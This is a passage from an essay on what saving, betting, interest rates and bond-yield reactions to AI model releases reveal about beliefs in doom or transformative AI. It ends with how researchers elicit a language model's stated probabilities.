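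Fear of losing a job, by contrast, is a reason to save more. Suppose the man thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will kill him, and that if it doesn't, it will take away his £50,000 of later income. He should then save about £33,000, compared with £25,000 if he expected neither disaster. Another commenter on the LessWrong question argued similarly that people who expect AI to create a permanent underclass have a reason to stay out of it, not to save less. Soares says he is "not really an AI job apocalypse guy", so this reason to save presumably applies less to him than to many people who worry about AI.

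Refusing to save is stronger evidence of pessimism when saving is a very good deal. In *The Doomsday Machine*, Daniel Ellsberg recalls working at the RAND Corporation, an American defense research institute, when its analysts believed the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear missiles. He and his colleague Alain Enthoven, both in their late twenties, didn't join RAND's "extremely generous" retirement plan because they didn't think they would live to collect on it. Nielsen (2026) quotes the passage in *No Need for Retirement When Utopia Is Around the Corner* and compares it to the mood at AI companies.

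How much a decision not to save reveals depends on the plan's generosity. If an employer doubled every pound he saved, the man with £50,000 of later income would save nothing only if he put his chance of surviving at 0.25 or less. Without the employer's contribution, the threshold is 0.5. Ellsberg's choice is probably good evidence that he meant what he said about nuclear war, though it is no evidence that he was right. The evidence is weaker because he described his reasons decades later and because people in their twenties often neglect their pensions.

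### An offer of money after the end of the world

An observer could interpret a refusal to save more easily by comparing it with what people in similar circumstances do when they don't expect a catastrophe. A group of economists had a chance to make this comparison in 2011. Harold Camping, the president of the Christian network Family Radio, had announced that the Rapture would occur on May 21. He said that God would take the saved to heaven that day, and that everyone else would suffer on a ruined Earth until God destroyed it on October 21. Family Radio spent tens of millions of dollars on publicity, including 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries.

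Camping's followers expected money to be worthless after May 21. On the two Sundays before that week, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) set up a table outside his Bible study in Alameda, California, for their study *The Economics of Faith*. They offered people a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum in four weeks. For comparison, they made the same offer outside a church in San Francisco to Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return but believe that nobody can know the date.

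Each participant saw a page of amounts from $1 to $500 and circled those they would rather have in four weeks than $5 now. A researcher then tossed coins to decide whether the choices would count. If they did, the researcher drew an amount at random from a bag. Participants who had circled that amount got a check for it, payable in four weeks, and everyone else got a $5 check they could cash immediately. Circling an amount affected which check participants received but not the size of either, so they did best by answering honestly.

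Half of the 29 Adventists would take $7 or less in four weeks instead of $5 now, and the average amount they required was about $20. Of the 23 Family Radio followers, 22 required at least $500, and the other required $200.

Augenblick and colleagues used the Adventists' choices to estimate how much the delay alone reduces the value of money. If $7 in four weeks is worth $5 now, a dollar in four weeks is worth 5/7 of a dollar now, provided the world continues. Write *p* for a follower's credence that it will continue. A follower who is indifferent between $5 now and $500 in four weeks must satisfy

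5 = *p* × (5/7) × 500, so *p* = 0.014.

This follower's credence in the Rapture is therefore 98.6%, and a follower who would turn down even $500 must be at least that confident. The same calculation gives 96.5% for the person who wanted $200. These figures assume risk neutrality. Augenblick and colleagues argue that risk-averse followers who had at least $500 must have been even more confident. In their model, someone who expects the Rapture saves little for afterward, so $500 would be especially valuable if the Rapture didn't come.

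Some followers may have doubted that strangers would honor a check a month later, but only extreme distrust could explain the result. Even if they trusted the researchers only a tenth as much as the Adventists did, the calculation would still give a credence of 86%.

Loyalty is harder to rule out. A follower with private doubts might have felt disloyal circling $400, like the sports fans who wouldn't bet against their own teams, or worried that God would see it as a lack of faith. The choices were private and the researchers recorded no names, which should have removed any wish to impress other followers but wouldn't have removed either of these motives.

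The cost of refusing out of loyalty depended on the number of coins tossed. Some participants' choices counted only if four coins all came up heads, a chance of about 6%, while others' counted if one coin, tossed alone, came up heads. If the choices counted, a patient person who was sure the world would continue could expect about $79 from the draw, against $5 for refusing every later payment. Refusing would have cost this person less than $5 on average with four coins and $37 with one. Plenty of fans gave up a few dollars for their team, but $37 is a lot to give up for a private gesture.

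Augenblick and colleagues varied the odds because they suspected that the followers had in some sense chosen their belief. If people think that believing will earn them a place in heaven, they may weigh that reward against the consequences of being wrong, which include having saved too little. Some should then give up the belief when they stand to lose more money by holding it. The followers' choices were much the same under both sets of odds, but the experiment included only 23 people and could have missed a moderate effect.

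The followers' choices also matched their words. The great majority said they were certain of the date, and several told the researchers that they were basing other decisions on that belief, much like the believers in news reports who were said to be spending their savings or winding down businesses. The researchers may even have underestimated the group's faith, because some people refused to take part, saying it was gambling or work on the Sabbath.

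This belief looks partly factual and partly religious by Van Leeuwen's tests. The followers relied on the prophecy even when that could cost them money, as people do with ordinary factual beliefs, though they did so just outside a Bible study. But members of an online forum about the prophecy barely changed their beliefs when the evidence came in. Two hours after the Rapture should have begun, the moderator posted a 6,600-word essay suggesting that it would come at midnight in Jerusalem. When midnight passed, somebody pointed out that the moderator hadn't allowed for daylight saving time. Members kept proposing new dates until May 23, when Camping announced that a "spiritual judgment" had taken place.

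### What surveys of savers and investors found

Many people have worried about nuclear war. In a Gallup poll at the end of 1983, 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more. By 1989 only 29% did. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, Slemrod (1986) suggested that this fear had affected how much Americans saved since the Second World War. He tested the idea by adding measures of the perceived threat to a standard model of national saving. But national saving also depends on taxes, wages and much else that changes over the decades.

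Comparing individuals is more informative. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who said they were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be adding to their savings and more likely to be drawing on them. They also planned to save less. The relationship held after controlling for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics, and was broadly consistent with the evidence on national saving.

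What people said about war was therefore some evidence of what they did with their money. But this kind of survey can't show that the fear caused the low saving. Financial trouble may make people gloomier about everything, and the controls may not have fully captured this. A world war also differs from extinction, because people who expected to survive one might have thought their savings would be worthless afterward, or badly needed.

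There is more evidence about ordinary expectations of death. In *YOLO*, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) surveyed about 4,500 people and found that the young underestimate their chances of survival while the old overestimate them. In a 2015 draft, Heimer and colleagues gave the example of a 28-year-old man who has a 99.4% chance of living another five years but puts it at 92.8%. Young people who gave more weight to rare dangers, such as plane crashes and animal attacks, were more pessimistic.

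Heimer and colleagues put the survival beliefs from their survey into a model of how people save over a lifetime. In the model, people give less weight to a future year if they doubt they will live to see it. Young people who held the surveyed beliefs saved 26% less than they would have with accurate ones, and retirees ran down their savings 27% more slowly. Using the surveyed beliefs also made the model fit data on actual spending much better. The 26% is a prediction rather than a measurement, but in the survey, people who were more pessimistic about survival were also more likely not to save, or to rely heavily on credit cards. This link was at least as large as the one between saving and knowledge of finance, and it remained after Heimer and colleagues controlled for income, education and numeracy.

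*Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2019) checked people's financial records, which neither of the surveys above did. The American investment company Vanguard ran the survey on its own customers and matched their answers to their anonymized accounts. Between February 2017 and June 2020 the survey collected 46,419 responses about the stock market and the economy. The average respondent had more than half a million dollars at Vanguard.

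Investors who expected higher returns from stocks held more of them, but the difference was small. An investor who expected one percentage point more over the next year held only about 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolio in stocks. The standard model of portfolio choice, which Robert Merton published in 1969, predicts roughly ten times as much. In its simplest form, the best share to hold in stocks is

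(expected return on stocks − safe interest rate)/(γ × σ²),

where γ is risk aversion and σ measures how much stock returns vary from year to year. With a γ of 4 and a σ of 20%, each extra percentage point of expected return should raise the share by 0.01/(4 × 0.04), or about 6 percentage points.

An observer who used this formula to infer beliefs from portfolios would badly underestimate how much people disagree. Suppose one investor expects stocks to return 5% and another expects 15%. On average, the more optimistic investor will hold about 7 percentage points more in stocks. The formula predicts a 6-point difference in holdings for every point of disagreement, so the observer would conclude that their forecasts differ by about one percentage point instead of ten.

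Giglio and colleagues tested whether the link looks weaker than it is because people report their expectations inaccurately, and concluded that this wasn't the main reason. They found stronger links among people who check their accounts often, trade often, feel confident in their forecasts, or hold their money in accounts where selling doesn't trigger a tax bill. An investor with all of these characteristics would respond to a change in expectations about three times as strongly as the average investor. Most people seem to have an opinion about the market but not get around to acting on it. A change in someone's expectations barely predicted when they would next trade, but when they did trade, they usually traded in the direction of their new opinion.

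Retirement contributions probably respond to beliefs even more slowly, since many people choose a percentage when they start a job and then leave it alone. Someone who became convinced last year that AI will kill everyone may still be paying into a pension only because they haven't changed that percentage. Inertia could equally explain why someone who stopped contributing after leaving a job ten years ago never started again.

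### Paying the pessimist first

Betting on the end of the world is a more deliberate act than leaving a pension contribution unchanged. A pessimist who won an ordinary bet couldn't collect, so the optimist has to pay first, and the pessimist pays back a larger sum later if the world still exists.

In January 2017, Bryan Caplan made a bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded MIRI and later wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017) gives the terms. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once. Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth by then. He also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI under their own control.

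At first sight, Yudkowsky's acceptance of the bet suggests that he put the chance of doom at 50% or more. He gained $100 for certain and would owe $200 only if the world survived. If a dollar is worth the same to him in 2017 and 2030, the bet was worth taking only if he put the chance of survival at 50% or less.

But the bet is also a loan. Doubling in 13 years corresponds to growth of 2^(1/13) − 1, or about 5.5% a year. Because the repayment rises with inflation, this is a *real interest rate*, meaning the rate after subtracting inflation. If Yudkowsky wanted $100 in 2017, he should have compared Caplan's offer with what other lenders would charge. Write *s* for his credence that the world will survive until 2030, and *r* for the real interest rate on an ordinary loan that he would repay in one sum at the end. His expected repayments are

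*s* × $200 on the bet, and *s* × $100 × (1 + *r*)^13 on the loan.

He won't have to repay the bank after the end of the world either, so *s* appears in the expected cost of both loans and doesn't affect which is cheaper. If the bank's real interest rate were 3%, he would owe it $147 in 2030 and should turn Caplan down even if he were certain of doom. If the rate were 8%, he would owe $272 and should prefer Caplan's money even if he thought AI was perfectly safe.

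The same reasoning applies to Caplan, whose other investments would also become worthless if the world ended. Caplan describes the deal as primarily a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could double his money without betting. His willingness to pay is therefore weak evidence of how likely he thinks doom is, although he calls the worry "fanciful" elsewhere in the same post. Yudkowsky also had another motive. He asked Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to keep the world from ending. This was presumably a joke, but the bet was only $100, so a joke would be a good reason to accept it.

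Yudkowsky's acceptance of the bet would be better evidence of his credence if an observer knew that he had no cheaper way to get the money, such as spending his own savings. Even then, the observer would need to know how patient he is. Suppose someone values a dollar 5% less for each year they have to wait. They would value $200 due in 13 years at about $103 today, so they would accept the bet with a credence in doom of just 3%.

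A shorter bet is harder to explain by impatience. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced that he had paid $250 to another pessimist, Greg Colbourn, who will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until January 1, 2030. Doubling in less than four years means a real interest rate of at least 19% a year. Over four years, someone who discounts the future by 5% a year would take Colbourn's side only if their credence in doom was about 39% or more.

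That is a much better bound than 3%, but it still assumes that the bettor can't get a cheaper loan. Many people can borrow for less than 19%, and those who accept such a bet anyway probably want something a bank loan doesn't offer, such as publicity. A public bet lets a pessimist show that they are serious, which may matter most to those who most want others to worry about AI. The price is therefore a poor measure of their credence, even if they are sincere.

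Caplan thinks borrowing to spend would be more revealing. He says he has never met anyone who expected AI to destroy the world and claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, which he thinks they obviously would do if they took their view seriously. How much someone borrows in total does depend on their credence, unlike the choice between a bet and a bank loan, but a pessimist needn't borrow very much. Suppose a man with logarithmic utility has £100,000 to spend now, will have another £100,000 in 13 years if the world survives, and can borrow at a real rate of 3%. If his credence in survival is 0.5, he should borrow about £12,000, or nothing on the terms of Caplan's 2017 bet.

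If he thought his chance of survival was only 0.1, he should borrow about £53,000 from the bank, which is closer to what Caplan has in mind. He would then owe about £78,000 of his later £100,000 and have £22,000 left to live on. Few banks would lend that much without security, and they would be even less likely to if he explained why he wanted it. He might also prefer to spend his time and money preventing the catastrophe. Soares says he does everything he can to stop it and doesn't think it is inevitable, which gives him a reason to keep enough money to live on if he succeeds.

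## What interest rates show about belief in transformative AI

One pessimist who stops saving has no noticeable effect on interest rates, but if most savers stopped, borrowers would have to offer much higher rates to attract lenders. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that interest rates should therefore show whether investors expect *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

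Chow and colleagues assumed that transformative AI would bring either explosive economic growth or human extinction. People who expect to be very rich or dead soon have little reason to save, so if investors expected transformative AI within a few decades, they would save less and long-term real interest rates would be high. Those rates were low, so investors apparently didn't expect it soon. If they were badly wrong, anyone who knew better could profit from their mistake.

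### How expected riches and expected extinction raise rates

The argument uses a standard equation called the Ramsey rule, after the same Frank Ramsey who wrote about the traveller at the crossroads:

*r* = ρ + δ + γ*g*

Here *r* is the yearly real interest rate, and ρ (rho) is impatience, or how much less people value something because it comes a year later. The symbol δ (delta) is the yearly probability that everyone dies, and *g* is the yearly growth in consumption. The measure of risk aversion from the betting calculations, γ, here measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. Someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra pound half as much if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2.

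Suppose a woman with a γ of 1 expects to spend 10% more next year than this year. An extra pound next year is then worth about 91p (1/1.10) to her today. If her impatience is 1%, that falls to 90p, so she will lend a pound only if she gets back at least £1.11. If she instead expects her spending to grow 2% and sees a 3% chance that everyone will die within the year, she needs 1.02/(0.99 × 0.97), or about £1.06. If everyone shares her expectations, interest rates have to reach about 11% in the first case and 6% in the second before anyone will lend.

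The table gives the real interest rate from the Ramsey rule for an impatience of 1%:

| What people expect each year | Real rate if γ is 1 | Real rate if γ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth, no risk of extinction | 3% | 5% |
| 2% growth, 3% risk of extinction | 6% | 8% |
| 10% growth, no risk of extinction | 11% | 21% |
| 30% growth, no risk of extinction | 31% | 61% |

Chow and colleagues used 30% growth as their benchmark for what AI would do if it stayed under human control.

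So far people have been certain how fast the economy will grow. In a longer version of their argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, added a term for uncertainty:

*r* = ρ + δ + γ*g* − ½γ²*v*

Here *v* is the variance of growth and *g* is now its average, both measured in the logarithm of consumption. The minus sign means uncertainty lowers interest rates, and this effect can outweigh that of a large increase in average wealth. Suppose people with a γ of 1 think AI is equally likely to double or halve what they can spend next year. On average, they expect to be 25% richer. But compared with a pound today, an extra pound next year will be worth half as much to them if their spending doubles and twice as much if it halves, an average of 1.25 times as much. They would therefore lend a pound even if they got only 80p back, a real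 interest rate of −20% before adding anything for impatience.

The price of a bond, like the price of the war ticket, reflects the probability of each outcome multiplied by the value of money in that outcome. If investors feared that AI would cause a disaster that left survivors poor, rather than extinction, they would therefore save more, and interest rates would fall.

### How low rates were

In autumn 2021, the UK government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%, so the buyers accepted a loss in purchasing power every year. In 2022, the real interest rate on 30-year US government bonds rose from −0.4% to 1.6%.

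To estimate how high rates should have been, Chow and colleagues put several forecasts of AI progress into a version of the Ramsey rule. They assumed that transformative AI would have a 15% chance of causing extinction and otherwise raise growth to 30% a year. Their main forecast came from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and gave about a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043. With no prospect of such AI, the model put the 30-year rate at 2.8%, which was already above the real figure. They therefore looked at how much each forecast added:

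| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were "decisively rejecting" the idea that transformative AI would arrive within ten years. Real rates in their data had never gone above 5%, and investors with a γ of 1 who shared the forecast in the last row would have pushed rates far above that.

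Interest rates are much weaker evidence against more modest beliefs. Rates rose by two percentage points in 2022 alone, which Chow and colleagues attributed mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks. A 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 should add half a point, which nobody could notice among changes of that size. Investors who took the possibility seriously but thought it unlikely would be almost impossible to distinguish from investors who had never heard of it.

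High rates also wouldn't have shown whether investors expected AI to turn out well or cause extinction. In the model, raising the chance that AI causes extinction from 0% to 100% increases the 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

Expectations of AI have grown since then, at least in the AI industry. But in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

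### Whether rates really follow expected growth

The argument fails if interest rates don't respond to expected growth in practice, and economists have disagreed about whether they do. Many earlier studies had to guess what inflation people expected in order to calculate real rates. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds, whose yields measure real rates more directly, and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. (A bond's *yield* is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until it is repaid.)

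An extra percentage point of expected growth over the next ten years was associated with a real interest rate about 0.6 percentage points higher when measured with inflation-linked bonds, but only about 0.2 points higher when measured by subtracting forecasters' expected inflation from ordinary bond yields. The researchers had more confidence in comparisons of how growth forecasts and real rates changed over time, which also showed a positive relationship. Their estimates of γ averaged 0.53.

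This supports the direction of the argument but suggests a smaller effect. If γ is 0.53, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 10% would raise real rates by about four percentage points, half as much as in the model. The evidence also comes from ordinary economic changes. Chow and colleagues excluded cases in which forecasts jumped by more than half a percentage point between surveys, and nothing in their data resembles a jump from 2% to 30%. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in real rate changes.

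"Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates" found essentially no direct evidence on whether a risk of extinction raises interest rates. The closest evidence it found was research on individuals, such as a study in Malawi where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment increased their life expectancy.

### Why nobody might correct the price

A few well-informed investors can often correct a market price by betting against everyone else. They would bet on rising rates by selling borrowed government bonds, which lose value when rates rise. Chow and colleagues pointed out that if rates rose by three percentage points, a fund holding long-term inflation-linked bonds would lose about 60% of its value. They estimated that investors could make $1 trillion in the US government bond market alone. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had written publicly about making such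 a bet.

A bet on rising interest rates pays only if other investors change their minds in time. Nobody collects if AI kills everyone before rates rise, and the winnings won't be worth much if AI makes everyone rich first. If an investor with a γ of 1 expects to be ten times richer when the bet pays off, each pound won will be worth a tenth as much to them as a pound today. Even with a 50% chance of success, the bet would have to offer more than £10 for every £1 at risk. An investor could therefore be convinced that transformative AI is coming and still have no reason to sell bonds.

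Chow and colleagues replied that this excuse works only if the investor believes both that AI will change the world very suddenly and that the market won't notice beforehand. If the change takes several years, other investors will see it happening and rates will rise while money is still useful. This seems right for an investor who can wait. But rates could fall first, and an investor who had borrowed heavily might have to give up the bet before other investors came to agree.

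Like Caplan, they argued that people who expect extinction should borrow, which benefits them even if market rates never rise. If enough people borrowed for this reason, rates would rise. But lenders limit how much anyone can borrow, and the Vanguard survey found that most people are slow to act on their financial opinions. Low rates are therefore better evidence about what the typical investor expects than about whether some investors expect transformative AI.

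### Believers who would keep saving

Other objections concern the claim that richer people value extra money less. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that economic growth is a single number for several different things, and some kinds of growth may give people new reasons to save. In 1900, for example, even a millionaire couldn't buy an antibiotic. If AI leads to equally valuable inventions, people might want to save for them however rich they expect to be. The economist Philip Trammell has shown that new goods can keep the value of extra money high while consumption grows without limit. Chow and colleagues accept that growth would then leave interest rates unchanged, though a risk of extinction would still raise them. They say the same about people who care only how their spending compares with everyone else's, because growth that makes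 everyone richer doesn't change anyone's relative position.

The gains from AI may also go to only some people. In their original post, Chow and colleagues thought this would make little difference to interest rates. They argued that asset prices depend mostly on wealthy people, so the few who stood to gain would push rates up by saving less. They also doubted that an economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone. Two models by the economist Caleb Maresca show that the effect on rates depends heavily on who gains and what they can do about it beforehand.

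*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that AI will take over all human work and that the wages will go to whoever controls the AI. In the main version of the model, households receive AI workers in proportion to the capital they own when transformative AI arrives, so a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more of them. Every household therefore saves heavily to get ahead of the others. Because they all do the same, they give up spending without gaining a larger share of the AI workers.

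Interest rates rise because a household's share of the AI workers depends only on the capital it owns, such as machines or company stock. Lenders give up capital that would have earned them a larger share, so they want a high interest rate in return. The table compares the main version of the model with one in which every household gets the same number of AI workers. Maresca used two forecasts of when AI will arrive, Cotra's and one from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions.

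| Forecast | Length of loan | Real rate if households share AI workers equally | Real rate if shares depend on wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 1 year | 3.05% | 9.85% |
| Cotra | 30 years | 7.21% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | 1 year | 3.07% | 16.34% |
| Metaculus | 30 years | 5.66% | 12.47% |

Even one-year loans become expensive in this model, which the Ramsey rule would predict only if people expected riches or extinction almost immediately. But the model's households start by saving around 80% of the economy's output, which Maresca admits is extreme. The result also depends on treating loans differently from capital. If loans counted as much as capital toward a household's share of AI workers, households would give up none of that share by lending, and this reason for high rates would disappear.

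Maresca reached the opposite conclusion a year later, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In Maresca's model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls to almost zero. At 11% growth, the Ramsey rule would give a safe rate of 12%, assuming a γ of 1 and an impatience of 1%. The extra return investors require for holding stocks instead of safe assets rises in the model from 6% to over 20%.

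The difference comes from workers who live on their wages and don't own stocks or other risky investments. They expect to lose their income to AI and have no share in its profits, so they put everything they can into safe savings. The Blockworks financial newsletter *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes Maresca, who writes that they do this "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". So much money goes into safe assets that borrowers pay very little interest. The investors who own the AI companies get richer, but they hold mostly stocks, so their gains do little to raise the safe rate.

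According to the same newsletter, Maresca regards the two models as the ends of the range of theoretical possibilities. People who believe in transformative AI push one-year rates to 16% in one model, while people with similar beliefs push them to zero in the other. Anyone inferring belief from interest rates therefore has to know what kind of wealth people think will protect them, and whether they can buy it.

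### What happened when new models came out

Interest rates depend on many things besides AI, so it is hard to learn much from their level about what investors believe about AI. Andrews and Farboodi, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), looked instead at how rates changed around the release of new AI models. If investors think AI won't affect the economy in the long run, the release of a new model shouldn't change the price of a 20-year government bond.

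One study examined 30 dates between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term US government bond yields fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation. The falls typically started 10 to 15 trading days before the release. News may have leaked out by then, since companies often let outside experts test a model early.

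Andrews and Farboodi distinguished good news from bad using a Metaculus question about when someone will first announce a general AI system that passes certain tests. The typical forecast moved earlier when 17 of the models were released, which suggests that those models were better than people had expected, and later when the other 13 were released. Nearly all of the clear evidence of falling yields came from the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier.

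Many other things also moved bond yields in these years, including inflation reports and central bank decisions. Andrews and Farboodi therefore picked sets of random dates 5,000 times, with the same number in each year as there were real releases, and checked how often yields changed as much around those dates. They also ran a second test in which they kept the release dates but shifted the record of yields forward or backward in time. The table gives the probability of results at least this extreme if the releases had no effect, after correcting for the number of bonds they tested:

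| Releases | Trading days on each side | Random dates | Shifted yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 3.9% | 8.0% |
| All 30 | 30 | 13.2% | 15.0% |
| 17 that moved the forecast earlier | 15 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 17 that moved the forecast earlier | 30 | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| 13 that moved the forecast later | 15 | 97.6% | 100% |
| 13 that moved the forecast later | 30 | 74.4% | 100% |

The evidence is fairly good for the shorter window, where larger changes in the forecast also tended to go with larger changes in long-term yields. It is weaker for the longer window, where this relationship could be due to chance. More than half of the releases came in 2025, many so close together that their windows overlap, which makes it hard to tell which release an investor was responding to.

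Andrews and Farboodi ruled out several simpler explanations. When they left out any one, two or three of the 17 release dates, yields still fell around the rest, though some of these results could have been due to chance. Accounting for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news made little difference. The falls in long-term yields were also larger than those around central bank meetings, inflation reports or big technology conferences.

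However, neither the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, nor the stock of the chipmaker Nvidia showed a clear change over the same windows. This is strange, because if investors were changing their minds about the future of the whole economy, we might expect them to revalue the company that makes most of the AI chips. Perhaps news about AI affects stocks in several ways that cancel out.

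### Reading a fall

The yields fell, but under the Ramsey rule, faster progress toward riches or extinction should raise them. Taken literally, the rule implies that better AI models made investors expect slower growth, a lower chance of an extreme outcome, or more uncertainty.

Andrews and Farboodi used bonds of different lengths to separate the effect of uncertainty from those of expected growth and extinction risk. If investors become less sure how fast the economy will grow in the long run, the range of possible outcomes widens with each year ahead, so rates should fall more for more distant years. A change in expected growth or in the yearly risk of extinction should lower all rates by about the same amount. They found that rates for years more than a decade ahead fell by about 0.098 percentage points per release, with hardly any difference between nearer and more distant years. Uncertainty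 therefore seems to explain little of the fall.

That leaves −0.098 = γ × (change in *g*) + (change in δ). If γ is 2 and only growth expectations changed, the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. If only δ changed, the average release lowered the perceived yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. Extreme outcomes in the model include unlimited plenty as well as extinction, because money would be useless in both.

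Over 30 releases, these changes add up to 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of yearly risk, which Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge is surprisingly large. The yearly risk can't fall by 2.93 points unless it started at least that high or other news raised it along the way. A yearly risk of 2.93% means a 26% chance of an extreme outcome over a decade. Bond investors are unlikely to have believed this in November 2022, when real rates were below 2%.

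A falling risk of extinction can't be the whole explanation. Ordinary and inflation-linked bonds would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in that risk alone should move their prices by the same percentage. But long-term ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-linked ones, which suggests that investors also expected lower inflation in the distant future.

Several other explanations don't require investors to have become gloomier about growth. In Maresca's 2026 model, good news about AI makes workers save more because they expect to lose their wages. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, an analysis by the large investment company PIMCO, describes a similar pattern in yields and suggests that people at risk of losing their jobs were saving as a precaution. The economist Ricardo Caballero has proposed almost the reverse, that AI makes wealthy people wealthier and they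 save much of what they gain.

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest that investors expect AI to increase tax revenue and so make US government debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this. The price of insurance against a US government default barely changed around the releases of new AI models, although it should have fallen if investors thought default had become less likely.

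None of these theories clearly explains why yields fell after good news about AI progress but didn't rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news wasn't really bad. Metaculus users also forecast whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, and their estimates rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 releases that brought general AI closer and by 0.5 points around the other 13. Their explanation is reasonable, but most of the changes in this forecast came from releases in 2022 and 2023, because by late 2023 users were already more than 95% sure.

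A larger difficulty is that Andrews and Farboodi mostly left out *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify. The companies in their main sample keep their flagship models closed, meaning that the inner workings are private. Others, including Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, released open-weight models during these years. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that long-term yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open-weight ones. All the releases together may therefore have had a smaller effect on yields than the closed releases alone.

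Investors may expect the two kinds of AI to have different effects. Perhaps open-weight models spread the benefits more widely, so workers feel less need to save. But nobody predicted this difference in advance, and dividing so few releases into groups makes it easier to find a pattern by chance. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their original 30, yields still fell around the releases that moved the forecast earlier, though the evidence was weaker.

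### When theories disagree about the direction

Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) quotes an early version of Andrews and Farboodi's results and answers its title question "No." A year later, after more releases showed much the same pattern, Andrews and Farboodi concluded that investors do take the possibility seriously. Each answer is reasonable given its assumptions. If good news about AI should raise yields, falling yields suggest that investors don't expect explosive economic growth. But investors who thought AI was irrelevant to the economy wouldn't have reacted at all. The event studies are therefore better evidence that investors think AI matters than of what they think it will do.

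The disagreement also weakens the original argument from low rates. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that investors expect transformative AI soon, and a 95% chance that rates would be low if investors didn't expect it. Under the Ramsey rule alone, the chance of low rates if investors did expect it might be only 5%, so after seeing low rates the observer should lower the 50% estimate to 5%. Now suppose the observer thinks the Ramsey rule alone and Maresca's 2026 model are equally likely to be right. In Maresca's model, rates are just as likely to be low whether or not investors expect transformative AI, so the same low rates should lower the estimate only to about 34%.

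Real rates above 10% would be much stronger evidence that investors expect transformative AI, because ordinary growth has never produced rates that high in Chow and colleagues' data. An observer would first have to rule out fear of government default and a central bank raising rates to fight inflation. Even then, the rates wouldn't show why investors were acting as they were. They could expect AI to make them rich, expect it to kill them, or be trying to acquire as much as they can before it arrives.

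## What a language model's stated probabilities are worth

Researchers can't infer a language model's beliefs from how it handles a pension or mortgage, so they usually begin by asking it what it thinks. The simplest way is to ask for a number, such as a 60% chance of rain, which is called a *verbalized probability*. Researchers can also ask "Will it rain tomorrow?" and look up the probability the model gave to "yes" as its next *token* (a word or piece of a word). This is a *token probability*. Or they can ask the question many times and count how often the model says yes.

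The three methods can disagree even if the model has a definite opinion. Suppose its credence in rain is 0.6 and it always gives the answer it thinks more likely. It will write "60%" when asked for a number, but its token probability for "yes" will be close to 1, and it will say yes nearly every time. The token probability and the count then measure how likely the model is to say yes, rather than how likely it thinks rain is.

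Counting how often a model gives the same one-word answer over repeated attempts just estimates the token probability. Counting provides more information when the model reasons in writing first, because each attempt may follow a different argument. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) also counts correct answers to neighboring questions, on the theory that a model with a well-founded belief about one fact should get related facts right too.

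The probability a model states may only reflect what it has learned people usually say about such events. *BASIL* (2025), a study of how models give way to users' opinions, uses the word "belief" only for the numbers a model reports and doesn't assume that they match anything inside the model.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) compared two of the methods on one model, Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning switched off. They gave it 160 short texts, each fitting exactly one of three labels. For each label they asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not. The probabilities of "yes" to these two questions should add up to 1.

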